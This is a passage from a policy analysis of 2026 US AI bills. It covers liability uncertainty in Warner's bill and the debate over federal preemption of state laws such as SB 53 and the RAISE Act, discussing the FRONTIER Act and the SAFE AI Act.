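The most serious objection to Warner's bill is that nobody can be sure what "reasonable expectations" or "foreseeable harm" would mean for an agent. Because the bill would fine companies for every affected user, a cautious company might not let its agent do anything useful. More precise rules would be easier to follow, but companies could also design around them. The FTC could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples, such as the choice between a 4% account with a commission and a 4.5% account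 without one. The presumption that comes with certification would also help.

### Federal law and state law

US lawmakers have disagreed for most of 2026 about whether a federal law should replace state laws on AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

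In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but thought overriding state laws made it harmful overall.

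On 23 July, the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that this draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

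By December, none of the three main frontier bills would override stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Warner's June draft would override only state laws inconsistent with it. This change may have made the bills harder to pass. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three, and it has one Republican backer.

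The case for a single federal law is strongest when states' requirements contradict each other. If one state required agents to keep a record of every choice for five years and another required them to delete it on request, a developer might need two versions of the same product. Many differences are less serious. A company can comply with both California's and New York's deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting the shorter one, although it still has to pay lawyers to track every state's rules.

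States have also passed laws while Congress was still debating. If a federal law overrode their rules on the day it passed but its own duties started 18 months later, developers would have fewer obligations in the meantime than they have now. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties that replace them take effect.
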